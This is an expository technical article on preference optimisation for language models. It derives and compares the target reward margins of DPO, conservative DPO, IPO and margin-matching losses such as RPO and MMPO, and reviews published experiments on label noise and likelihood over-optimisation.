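# Iterated preference optimisation of language models using reward margins

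## Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

Preference optimisation is a late stage of language model training that makes a model favour the responses people prefer. By then the model can already continue text and follow instructions. Developers collect two responses to the same prompt, and a person or another model picks the better one. Training then raises the probability of the better response relative to the other. Some methods also use how much better it was, and many repeat the cycle several times on new responses.

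Suppose a prompt asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Response A is "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water so it stops cooking." Response B is "About ten minutes." Response C is "About two minutes", which is wrong. A reader slightly prefers A to B and strongly prefers A to C, but the binary label is the same for both pairs because it records only which response the reader preferred.

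A reward model keeps that difference by giving each response to a prompt a numerical score. It is usually a language model with one extra layer on top. The reward margin is one response's score minus another's for the same prompt. If A scores 4, B scores 3 and C scores 1, A has a margin of 1 over B and 3 over C. The sign of the margin gives the same information as the label, and its size also shows how far apart the two scores are.

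Developers often have this extra information and discard it. Annotators may grade responses from 1 to 5, but according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to reduce the grades to "chosen" and "rejected", so a pair graded 5 and 2 loses its margin of 3. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes the same problem in a preference dataset where NVIDIA's own reward model had ranked most of the pairs. Some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones and others were much worse, but the standard training loss used only the order.

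### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley-Terry model connects scores with labels. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a model of paired comparisons, and chess ratings rest on essentially the same formula. Write r(A) for the score of response A, with the prompt understood. The probability that A beats B is then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

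where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Put another way, the reward margin is the natural logarithm of the odds: 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and 3 means about 20 to 1.

Developers train a reward model by finding the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) averaged over the dataset. Each label records only which response won, but the margin between fitted scores can reflect how often one kind of response beats another. If one kind wins 95 times in 100, the best-fitting scores are about 3 apart. Real datasets seldom show such frequencies for any single pair, because each pair typically has one annotation or at most a few, as Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024)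 note in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. The reward model therefore has to estimate the margin from similar pairs elsewhere in the data.

The preference probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding 100 to all of those scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another. The meaning of a margin also depends on its unit. In Bradley-Terry units, a margin of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1, but a difference of three points on an annotator's five-point scale need not correspond to those odds.

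The model also assumes that a single score per response is enough to describe preferences. If A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 2 higher than C, then A must score 3 higher than C. No set of scores can fit a population in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Reward with a penalty

With a reward model in hand, a developer could train the language model simply to score as high as possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons against it. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and a model that chases the maximum can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers and lose its variety. The usual remedy is a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is a frozen model, normally the language model as it stood before preference training. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained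 model gives to response y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability. The objective is to maximise

(average of r(y) over responses y drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over responses drawn from the trained model, of the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. It is zero if the two models agree on every response and positive otherwise. Because the average is over the trained model's own responses, the penalty is large when the trained model produces text that the reference model would almost never produce, but small when it stops producing some of the reference model's responses. For example, a model that drops half of the reference model's output, measured by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion has a divergence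 of only log 2, about 0.69. β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty, and a large β keeps the trained model close to the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution, which was known before DPO and which Rafailov and colleagues derive in full. The reward and the penalty are both averages over the same responses, so they merge into one average, of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

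log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β.

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the first logarithm:

log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The average of this expression would be a KL divergence if the terms in the denominator summed to one over all responses. They do not, so divide them by their sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). The correction leaves a term −log Z standing outside the average. Z depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, and training changes none of these. What remains to minimise is a true KL divergence, and it reaches its lowest value, zero, exactly when the two distributions coincide:

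π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The best model under the penalty thus takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that they sum to one. (The derivation lets the model take any distribution whatever. A real network only approximates it.)

For two responses to the same prompt, Z drops out of the ratio:

π_opt(A)/π_opt(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

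If the reference model is equally likely to write A and B, a reward margin of 1 gives final odds of 2.7 to 1 with β = 1, 7.4 to 1 with β = 0.5, and about 22,000 to 1 with β = 0.1. A margin of 3 with β = 1 gives 20 to 1. The ideal solution therefore depends on the size of the margin, and the optimal model treats the near-tie between A and B quite differently from C's loss by a wide margin.

The formula is hard to use directly because Z is a sum over every possible response. For responses of 100 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from a vocabulary of 100,000, the sum has 10^500 terms. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), avoids computing the sum. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to increase the score minus the penalty. This works, but it requires keeping several models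 in memory and generating text throughout training.

### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Used this way, the equation gives every response a reward computed from probabilities alone. Any trained model π is optimal for some reward function, relative to a reference model π_ref, and its implicit reward is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this constant can be ignored, because reward functions that differ only by a fixed amount for each prompt produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal model. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, every class of such equivalent reward functions contains an implicit reward of this form.

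In a pair the awkward term disappears. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z is the same for both, and subtraction removes it:

r(A) − r(B) = β [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))] = βΔ.

The quantity in square brackets is the log-ratio gap, Δ. Multiplying Δ by β gives the implicit margin, the reward difference implied by the trained model's probabilities. Computing the margin only requires running each model over the two texts, without sampling or summing over responses.

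The implicit margin measures movement away from the reference model, so a response can have the higher implicit reward and still be the less probable of the two. For example, suppose the reference model gives A a log-probability of −40 and B one of −35, and training moves these to −38 and −36. The log-ratios are +2 for A and −1 for B, so Δ is 3. With β = 0.1, the implicit margin is 0.3, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry probability of 57% in favour of A, but the trained model is about seven times as likely to write B as to write A.

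The last step is to put the implicit margin into the loss that trains a reward model. With the winner as the first response, the DPO loss for one pair is

−log σ(βΔ),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The language model now takes the place of the reward model, and the reinforcement learning stage falls away. Each update pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, with a strength proportional to σ(−βΔ), which is the probability that the implicit margin gives to the wrong outcome.

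| Implicit margin βΔ | Probability that the winner wins | DPO loss | Weight of the update, σ(−βΔ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Training normally starts from the reference model, so every pair begins in the row for 0. The loss then pushes hardest on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, and only weakly on those it already separates well.

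The DPO loss uses only which response won, not the reward model's scores, so it treats A against B and A against C alike. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, distinguish between a qualitative signal, which response is better, and a quantitative one, how much better it is. DPO can infer how much better a response is only as a reward model does, from how often labels agree across many pairs, because a single label on one pair gives no frequency. Other losses use the reward model's margin directly. Margin matching, for example, trains the implicit margin to equal a scaled reward margin. This adds a modest amount of computation. As Fisch and colleagues point out, developers can score the whole dataset once, in parallel, before training, and scoring a finished response is much faster than generating one.

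### Offline training, online training and rounds

The loss does not specify where the responses come from. In offline training, they exist before training begins. In their basic recipe, for example, Rafailov and colleagues sample two responses per prompt from the reference model, collect labels, then train on the fixed dataset. Often the responses come from a different model. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, took the chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. Such responses can differ from what the model being trained would write. When the model behind a public dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their reference model on the chosen responses to narrow this gap.

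In online training, the model generates responses to a small batch of prompts at each step, the reward model scores them, and one update follows before the next batch. The comparisons therefore always use text that the current model produces. Online training is slower because each step has to wait for new text.

A round is one cycle of sampling responses, scoring them and training, after which the new model starts the next cycle. In the offline version that Sun and colleagues set out in pseudocode, the current model generates two responses to each prompt in a set, the reward model scores them all, and the model trains on the resulting dataset before generating any more. All the text for a round can therefore be generated in one large parallel batch. In their scheme the new model also becomes the next reference model, so the penalty restarts from zero. Online training can also run in rounds,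 in which case a new round begins when the reference model changes.

Some papers use "iteration" more loosely. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* describes three "iterations" of training with its margin-based loss. Each starts from the previous checkpoint and uses it as the reference model, but the report describes a single preference dataset for all three, containing 300,000 examples with responses from several intermediate models.

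Lambert writes that DPO and related methods are still widely used in leading models because they are simple and let developers test changes to the data quickly. Reward margins and repeated rounds give up some of that simplicity. Where a reward model has already chosen the preferred responses, its margin adds only an estimate of how much better each one is, and that estimate may be poor. Experiments are needed to test whether training with the margins produces a better model than training on the same pairs without them, and whether a second, third or fourth round keeps improving the model when each may depend on the same reward model.

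## The margins that DPO, conservative DPO and IPO aim for

If all the labels for a pair agree, the DPO loss always decreases as the implicit margin grows. Other losses use the same binary labels but reach their minimum at a finite margin. The losses are easy to compare by their target margin, which is the implicit margin that minimises the loss for a given pair.

### Deriving the targets

Suppose that the first response in a pair wins with probability p, so a large number of labels would favour it in a fraction p of cases. When it wins, the DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ). When it loses, the responses swap places, Δ changes sign and the loss is −log σ(−βΔ). The average is

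−p log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) log σ(−βΔ).

The slope of this expression with respect to βΔ is σ(βΔ) − p, which is zero when σ(βΔ) = p. Solving for the margin gives

βΔ = log(p/(1 − p)) = logit(p).

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so DPO's target is the Bradley-Terry reward margin for a pair with win probability p. This target has no upper limit as p approaches 1.

Conservative DPO splits each label between the two possible outcomes. The recorded winner gets weight 1 − ε and the recorded loser gets ε, where the flip rate ε is the assumed share of wrong labels:

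−(1 − ε) log σ(βΔ) − ε log σ(−βΔ).

Over many labels, the average weight on a win for the first response is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). This replaces p in the DPO calculation, so the target is βΔ = logit((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)).

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses a squared error. With the recorded winner first, its loss is

(Δ − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ (tau) is the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference model, like β in DPO. When the first response loses, its target is −1/(2τ) instead. An average of squared errors is smallest at the average of the targets, which is p/(2τ) − (1 − p)/(2τ), or

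Δ = (p − 1/2)/τ.

| Probability p that the first response wins | DPO, βΔ | Conservative DPO with ε = 0.1, βΔ | IPO, Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.25/τ |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.4/τ |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.49/τ |
| 1 | infinite | 2.20 | 0.5/τ |

The last row describes most real data. When a pair has only one annotation, the recorded winner's observed win rate is 100%, whatever its win rate would be among many annotators.

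A finite target can still mean a large change to the model. With β and τ both at 0.1, a single label gives a target Δ of 5 under IPO and 22 under conservative DPO. Reaching these targets multiplies the odds of writing the winner rather than the loser, relative to the reference model, by about 150 under IPO and 3.5 billion under conservative DPO. Tang, Guo and colleagues place DPO and IPO in a family called generalized preference optimization, whose members differ only in the convex function they apply to the margin. The shape of that function determines how strongly the loss holds the model near its reference.

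### Conservative DPO and wrong labels

Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO in 2023 for datasets in which some labels are wrong. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) explains the reasoning. If one label in ten is wrong, a model should never assign any single label more than a 90% probability of being correct, which corresponds to a margin of ln 9, or about 2.20. Classifiers are often trained with the same technique, called label smoothing.

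DPO weights each update by σ(−βΔ), and conservative DPO subtracts ε from that weight. With ε = 0.1, a pair's weight starts at 0.4 instead of 0.5 and falls to zero at a margin βΔ of 2.20. At a margin of 3 the weight is about −0.05, so the update reduces the margin.

This limits confidence but does not correct the errors. Suppose the first response truly wins 90% of the time and annotators reverse 10% of the labels. The recorded win rate is then 82%. DPO's target on these labels is 1.52, already below the correct 2.20. Conservative DPO mixes in the flip rate a second time and arrives at 1.13, further from the truth. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues therefore propose robust DPO, which subtracts the reversed loss where conservative DPO adds it:

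[(1 − ε) · loss for the recorded order − ε · loss for the reverse order] / (1 − 2ε).

This brings the target back to 2.20 when there are many labels. But with one label there is no finite target, because the weight of the update never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 for ε = 0.1.

In their main experiment, a GPT-2 Large model completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They reversed 40% of the labels and trained for 1,000 steps. The mean reward was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO, 0.82 with IPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. DPO beat conservative DPO at four of the five checkpoints. The order was the same with Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, where DPO improved the starting model's win rate by 46%, conservative DPO by 39% and robust DPO by 51%.

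These results are evidence against using conservative DPO to correct for random label errors. At a flip rate of 0.4, its target margin for a single label is only 0.41, so training may have changed the model too little. The results also show that an infinite target margin can be harmless in a short run, since the method that pushed the margin hardest did best.

Annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, so a single flip rate describes them only crudely. *RE-PO* instead estimates the probability that each individual label is correct. *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* covers errors that are more common in one direction than the other.

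### IPO and win rates

IPO comes from a different argument, about what training should maximise. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start with the probability that a response from the trained model beats one from a fixed comparison model. They apply an increasing function to that probability, average the result and subtract τ times the KL divergence from the reference model. If the function is the logit and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best model is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

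The logit heavily rewards near-certainty. Raising a win probability from 90% to 98.8% increases the logit as much as raising it from 50% to 90%, and reaching 100% makes it infinite, so no finite penalty can outweigh that last step. IPO uses the probability itself instead of its logit (hence "identity"). The quantity to maximise is then an ordinary win rate, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty still has an effect even when every label agrees.

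For example, suppose the reference model writes two responses equally often, and one is always preferred to the other. The model that minimises DPO's loss writes the preferred response every time, for any β. The model that minimises IPO's loss writes it with probability σ(0.5/τ), which is 51% at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1.

A win rate also needs no Bradley-Terry assumption, so it exists even when majority preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can fit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO still leads to the same model in that case as RLHF with the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, provided that a finite best fit exists. The scores then only approximate what people prefer, whereas IPO's objective is defined directly on the preferences.

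That advantage depends on how developers collect the data. The proof that minimising IPO's squared error maximises a win rate requires both responses in a pair to be sampled independently from the same distribution (online IPO samples both from the current model). Datasets that take the winners from a large model and the losers from a small one, such as Olmo 3's, do not meet this condition. The loss still has a target margin for each pair, but minimising it is no longer equivalent to maximising the win rate.

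Fixed targets can also conflict. If the egg-boiling data hold two labels, A over B and B over C, IPO's target of 0.5/τ for each pair puts A 1/τ above C. If a third label, A over C, is added, its target is also 0.5/τ, and the best compromise puts A only 2/(3τ) above C. Fisch and colleagues prove the general version of this result and point out that it is odd, since direct evidence that A beats C should not bring the two closer together. It happens because a squared error penalises a gap for being too large as well as too small.

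### Where an infinite target can lead

DPO's target margin is infinite when all the labels for a pair agree, and in small samples this is common even where people disagree. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that wins 80% of the time. Its target should be 1.39, but three independent labels will all favour it with probability 51%, which makes the target infinite. With only one label, the target is always infinite.

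The result appears in a toy problem with three possible responses, where each pair has one label and the labels agree on a ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved essentially all probability to the top response at every penalty strength τ tested. IPO stayed closer to the reference model as τ increased.

Fisch and colleagues study the best models under DPO for larger datasets, assuming that the pairs are disjoint (no response appears in more than one pair) and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. Under these assumptions, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, relative to the reference model, tends to infinity for every pair and every positive β. A larger β slows this growth because the model reaches a given implicit margin at a smaller Δ. For example, a margin of 5 requires a Δ of 50 at β = 0.1 but only 5 at β = 1.

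The same analysis shows that the loss barely constrains the probability of the winning responses. A model reaches the minimum when every losing response has a probability of zero and every winning response has a probability above zero, however small. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to text that appears nowhere in the dataset.

Suppose the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −40 to A and −42 to C, and training lowers these to −60 and −162. The log-ratios are −20 and −120, so their difference Δ is 100, and with β = 0.1 the implicit margin is 10. The DPO loss is about 0.00005, close to its minimum of zero, although the model is now almost 500 million times less likely to write the good answer than it was before training.

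Even with a finite target, both responses can lose probability while Δ stays at that target, because the target fixes only the difference between their log-ratios. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique best model only if the comparisons cover every response that the reference model could write. Their counterexample compares only two of three responses, so the third can take any share of the probability without changing the loss.

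### Shared parameters and early stopping

Training does not necessarily reach a bad minimum that exists. If each response had its own adjustable score, ordinary gradient steps from the reference model would raise every winner's score and lower every loser's, and the winners would not become less probable. Real models share parameters across responses, which changes the outcome in two ways.

If many similar pairs have conflicting labels and the model cannot tell the pairs apart, the effective p for the group is below 1, so the target margin is finite. This protection against an infinite target weakens as a model becomes large enough to memorise individual pairs. Fisch and colleagues note that language models can have billions of parameters, far more than the number of labels.

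The other is harmful. Fisch and colleagues study a "bag-of-words" model, in which the probability of a response depends on how often each word occurs but not on word order. Training this model to prefer "about ten minutes" to "about two minutes" raises only "ten" and lowers only "two", because "about" and "minutes" occur in both responses. Probability moves towards "ten ten ten", and an upper bound on the probability of the preferred response falls with each step. The damage comes sooner when the two responses are similar. Stopping early enough to protect such pairs can leave the model undertrained on pairs that differ more.

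Early stopping keeps training far from DPO's infinite target. If gradient steps changed nothing but Δ for one pair, a large implicit margin would grow by only about 0.69 each time the number of steps doubled. Developers often train for a single pass through the data, so the margin they reach depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on the loss. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li therefore analyse noisy labels after a limited number of steps instead of at convergence.

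NVIDIA's 2024 *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* describes how the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses both fell consistently under DPO while the gap between them grew, even when the chosen responses were good. Longer training led to overfitting, and gains on one benchmark usually came with losses on another. NVIDIA searched values of β between 0.0003 and 0.003. At β = 0.001, an implicit margin of 1 requires a Δ of 1,000, so the model can move very far from its reference before the updates weaken.

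NVIDIA's remedy was to add a small multiple of the ordinary fine-tuning loss, −log π(winner), which rises without limit as the winner's probability approaches zero. Unlike the DPO loss, this term depends on the winner's absolute probability. It also makes the quality of the winners matter more, and NVIDIA used its reward model to select pairs with good winners.

A moderate fall in the likelihood of the preferred response is not necessarily a problem, because that response is only one of many good answers. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Cohere models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a third loss, using six settings for each. They used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models. A higher likelihood for the preferred responses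 did not reliably improve the results. Slightly lower likelihoods went with more varied output and better performance on new prompts.

In the 7-billion-parameter runs, win probabilities fell when likelihood gaps became very large, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps. IPO's finite target therefore did not prevent the decline. Shi and colleagues identify two warning signs in the model's next-token predictions. The ten most likely tokens begin to account for less of the total probability, and the entropy among those ten, a measure of how evenly they share probability, starts to fall.

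### When the reference model favours the losing response

A model can reach its target margin and still write the loser more often than the winner. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, analyse when this happens. Under the penalised objective, the best model's log-odds of writing the winner over the loser are

log-odds under the reference model + reward margin/β.

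With a reward margin of 1 and β = 0.1, the second term is 10. If the reference model's log-odds are −15, the best model's are −5, so the best model is still about 150 times more likely to write the loser than the winner. Such starting points are easy to find. The probability of a whole response shrinks with every added token, so a reference model will usually give a long, careful answer a much lower probability than a short one, even when people prefer the long one.

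Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the best model under RLHF gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Otherwise, they argue, DPO can reduce its loss but settle on a model that still gives the rejected response the higher probability, because the updates weaken as the margin grows. Their alternative adds constraints that push the preferred response's probability above the rejected one's.

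However, the algebra behind DPO does not need that condition. It equates the reward margin with the implicit margin, whichever response is more probable. With enough Bradley-Terry labels, DPO and RLHF therefore have the same best model in the example above, with log-odds of −5. In practice, though, a low DPO loss still does not show that a model will usually write the preferred response.

How hard it is to reverse the reference model's preference depends on β and the starting point. In the example, the two responses become equally likely when Δ reaches 15, where the implicit margin is 1.5 and the DPO update still has a weight of 0.18. If the pair starts at −50 instead, the weight is only 0.007 when the responses become equally likely. DPO's target for a single label is infinite, so it always lies beyond this point, though training may approach it slowly. IPO's target is finite and may fall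 short. At τ = 0.1 its target Δ is 5, so a pair that starts at −15 should finish at −10, with the losing response still far more likely. This limit protects a good reference model from one unreliable label, but it can also leave a bad model's mistakes in place.

### One target for every label

Answer A beats B by a reward margin of 1 and C by a margin of 3, but with a single label per pair, each loss sets the same target for both pairs. The target is infinite for DPO, 2.20 for conservative DPO at ε = 0.1, and 0.5/τ for IPO. The model therefore learns to move away from the correct answer B as much as from the wrong answer C.

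Changing the settings moves both targets together. In conservative DPO, a flip rate ε of 0.27 gives a target of 1, which suits A against B, and an ε of 0.05 gives a target of about 3, which suits A against C. A single ε for the dataset cannot suit both pairs. NVIDIA's RPO family can reproduce these losses as special cases, and it also allows the target to vary from pair to pair with the reward margin.

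## Training the model to match the reward margin

Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) trains the implicit margin of each pair towards that pair's reward margin, so pairs with a larger difference in reward get a larger target. NVIDIA introduced RPO in 2024 as a single loss, and Sun and colleagues later extended it to a family of losses that use the same target.

Write a for the implicit margin and b for the scaled reward margin:

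a = βΔ

b = η · (score of the first response − score of the second)

The loss for a pair is a distance D(a, b), which is zero when a equals b and positive otherwise. Swapping the two responses reverses the signs of both a and b but leaves the distance unchanged, so the loss can be computed from the two scores without a separate label for the winner.

### One training step

Answers A and C from the egg-boiling example have scores of 4 and 1, so their reward margin is 3. With η = 1, the target b is also 3. In offline training, this target never changes.

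At each step, the trained model and the frozen reference model both compute log-probabilities for the two answers. Suppose the reference model gives A −40 and C −42, while the partly trained model gives them −38 and −45. The log-ratios are +2 and −3, so their difference Δ is 5, and with β = 0.1 the implicit margin a is 0.5. This is below the target of 3, so the update raises A's log-probability relative to C's. Later updates do the same until a reaches 3, at Δ = 30. If a goes above 3, the updates lower A's log-probability relative to C's.

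The reward margin between A and B is only 1. If a is 0.5 for this pair too, it is 0.5 below its target, while a for the pair of A and C is 2.5 below. DPO updates both pairs with the same strength, 0.38, and never reverses the direction of either update, even if a exceeds its target.

If the model matched the target for every possible pair, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) would equal η/β times the score of y, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This is the formula for the best model under the penalised objective with a penalty weight of β/η. Fisch and colleagues prove the result for a squared distance with η = 1. The proof requires finite scores and data that could include any two responses to any prompt, but it does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. The scores can therefore come from any reward model, including one much larger than the model in training.

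The proof applies to an ideal case, because real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt. As with IPO, matching the margins between those responses leaves the probabilities of the other responses undetermined.

### The squared distance

The simplest choice of D is ½(a − b)². Fisch and colleagues use it, without the factor of ½, in a method called distilled DPO:

(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − βΔ)².

Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is usually called distillation. Here the trained model learns to reproduce the reward model's margins. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical reason for squaring the difference between the two models' margins. If each measured margin equals the true margin plus normally distributed noise, minimising the squared error finds the margins that make the measurements most probable.

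With this distance, β and η do the same job. The loss reaches its minimum when

Δ = (η/β) · reward margin,

so doubling η moves the target exactly as far as halving β. Write m for the reward margin. Multiplying η by a factor c gives

(βΔ − cηm)² = c² · ((β/c)Δ − ηm)²,

which is the loss for a smaller β, times a constant. That constant acts like a change in the learning rate. Sun and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so the constant has little effect. They fixed η at 1 for the squared distance and tuned only β.

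### The Bernoulli KL distance

NVIDIA's original loss compares win probabilities instead of margins. It converts a and b into σ(a) and σ(b), the probabilities that the first response wins according to the trained model and the reward model. It then takes the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, each of which describes a single event with two possible outcomes:

D = σ(b) log[σ(b)/σ(a)] + (1 − σ(b)) log[(1 − σ(b))/(1 − σ(a))].

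The slope of the loss with respect to a determines the update. This slope is a − b for the squared distance, σ(a) − σ(b) for the KL distance, and σ(a) − 1 for DPO, with the winner as the first response. The update raises a when the slope is negative.

| Implicit margin a | Target b | Squared, a − b | KL, σ(a) − σ(b) | DPO, σ(a) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.12 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 6 | −6 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
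| 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 6 | −3 | −0.04 | −0.05 |

At the start of training, when a is 0, DPO pushes equally hard on a near-tie and on a lopsided pair. The KL distance pushes about four times as hard on the lopsided pair, and the squared distance twelve times as hard. The slope of the squared distance has no upper limit, so a few pairs with extreme scores can dominate a batch, whereas the slope of the KL distance stays between −1 and 1.

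In the third row of the table, the two responses are nearly tied, but the model has separated them too strongly. Both matching losses narrow the gap, but DPO keeps widening it. NVIDIA designed RPO to address this problem, because DPO was training its model to avoid rejected responses that were almost as good as the chosen ones.

In the fourth row, the implicit margin is only half its target. The slope of the squared distance is still half its initial size, but the KL slope is almost zero because the two win probabilities, 95% and 99.8%, are already close. KL matching therefore enforces small targets fairly strictly and large ones only loosely.

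This makes β and η separate settings under the KL distance. Their ratio still determines the target Δ, but η also determines the relative strength of the first updates across pairs. For example, when a is 0 and η = 0.1, a pair with a reward margin of 3 gets an update about three times as strong as a pair with a margin of 1, so the updates are roughly proportional to the margins, as they are under the squared distance. With η = 1, the wider-margin pair's update is about twice as strong. With η = 10, the updates are practically equal, and KL matching starts out like DPO.

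Developers' settings can make the target unreachable. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of reasoning models, gives η = 3 and β = 0.00001 for its online RPO training. A reward margin of 1 then has a target b of 3, which requires a Δ of 300,000. Even a Δ of 100, a very large change to a model, would give an implicit margin of only 0.001. Unless Δ becomes enormous, σ(a) therefore stays near 0.5 and the slope near 0.5 − σ(b). In practice, the reward margin sets the weight of each pair's update, and the loss never pulls the model back. The small learning rate and the limit of 500 steps per round do more than the penalty to keep the model near its reference.

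### Soft labels and margin matching preference optimisation

The KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions, and the names for the two orders are confusing. Sun and colleagues call their version "backward" KL, but many texts would call it forward KL because it puts the target distribution first and the model second. The penalty in RLHF uses the opposite order, with the trained model first. Sun and colleagues' appendix also gives the same formula for the forward and backward versions, so anyone implementing the loss should follow the formula rather than the name.

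With the target first, the KL distance equals

−σ(b) log σ(a) − (1 − σ(b)) log σ(−a)

plus a term that does not depend on the trained model. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with a soft label, a probability between 0 and 1 in place of a definite winner. It is also conservative DPO with a separate flip rate for each pair, ε = 1 − σ(b), so near-ties and lopsided pairs no longer have to share one rate.

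*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO; Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) reaches nearly the same loss in a different way. It starts from DPO and replaces the label with σ(γm), where m is the difference between two quality ratings and γ is a scaling factor. Since γ plays the same role as η, the updates are identical to those of KL matching. Unlike in KL matching, the margin can come from any quality ratings, not only those of a reward model. In the paper's example, ratings of 10 and 1 give a soft label of 0.95, and ratings of 10 and 7 give 0.7.

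MMPO was tested on two preference datasets. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had rated responses from 1 to 10. In SHP, a collection of replies to Reddit posts, the scores came from users' votes. The trained models were evaluated on MT-Bench, a chat test in which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 6.84 before preference training. Training on UltraFeedback raised its score to 7.53 with MMPO and 7.40 with DPO. Training on SHP raised it to 7.23 with MMPO but lowered it to 6.49 with DPO. On UltraFeedback, IPO scored 6.50 and conservative DPO scored 7.12 at both flip rates tested. Conservative DPO uses the same soft label for every pair, so its lower score than DPO suggests that soft labels help only when they differ between pairs.

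The MT-Bench gain of 0.13 on UltraFeedback is small for such a noisy benchmark. In their own tests, Sun and colleagues found that MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much during training to show effects that were clear on other measures. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the gain on UltraFeedback was only 0.01.

The gain of 0.74 on SHP is more convincing, but a simpler method achieved most of it. Kim and colleagues trained with DPO after dropping every SHP pair whose scores differed by five or less. This left 57% of the data and raised DPO's score to 7.08. Much of the benefit on SHP may therefore come from giving less weight to pairs where the votes hardly separate the two replies. On UltraFeedback, dropping pairs with small margins made DPO worse, so those pairs evidently contained useful information.

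In the third pass through UltraFeedback, DPO's implicit margins on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-Bench score fell, while MMPO's margins stayed moderate and its score rose. MMPO's win probabilities were also more accurate. On human preference datasets, the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy was 0.10 for MMPO and 0.20 for DPO.

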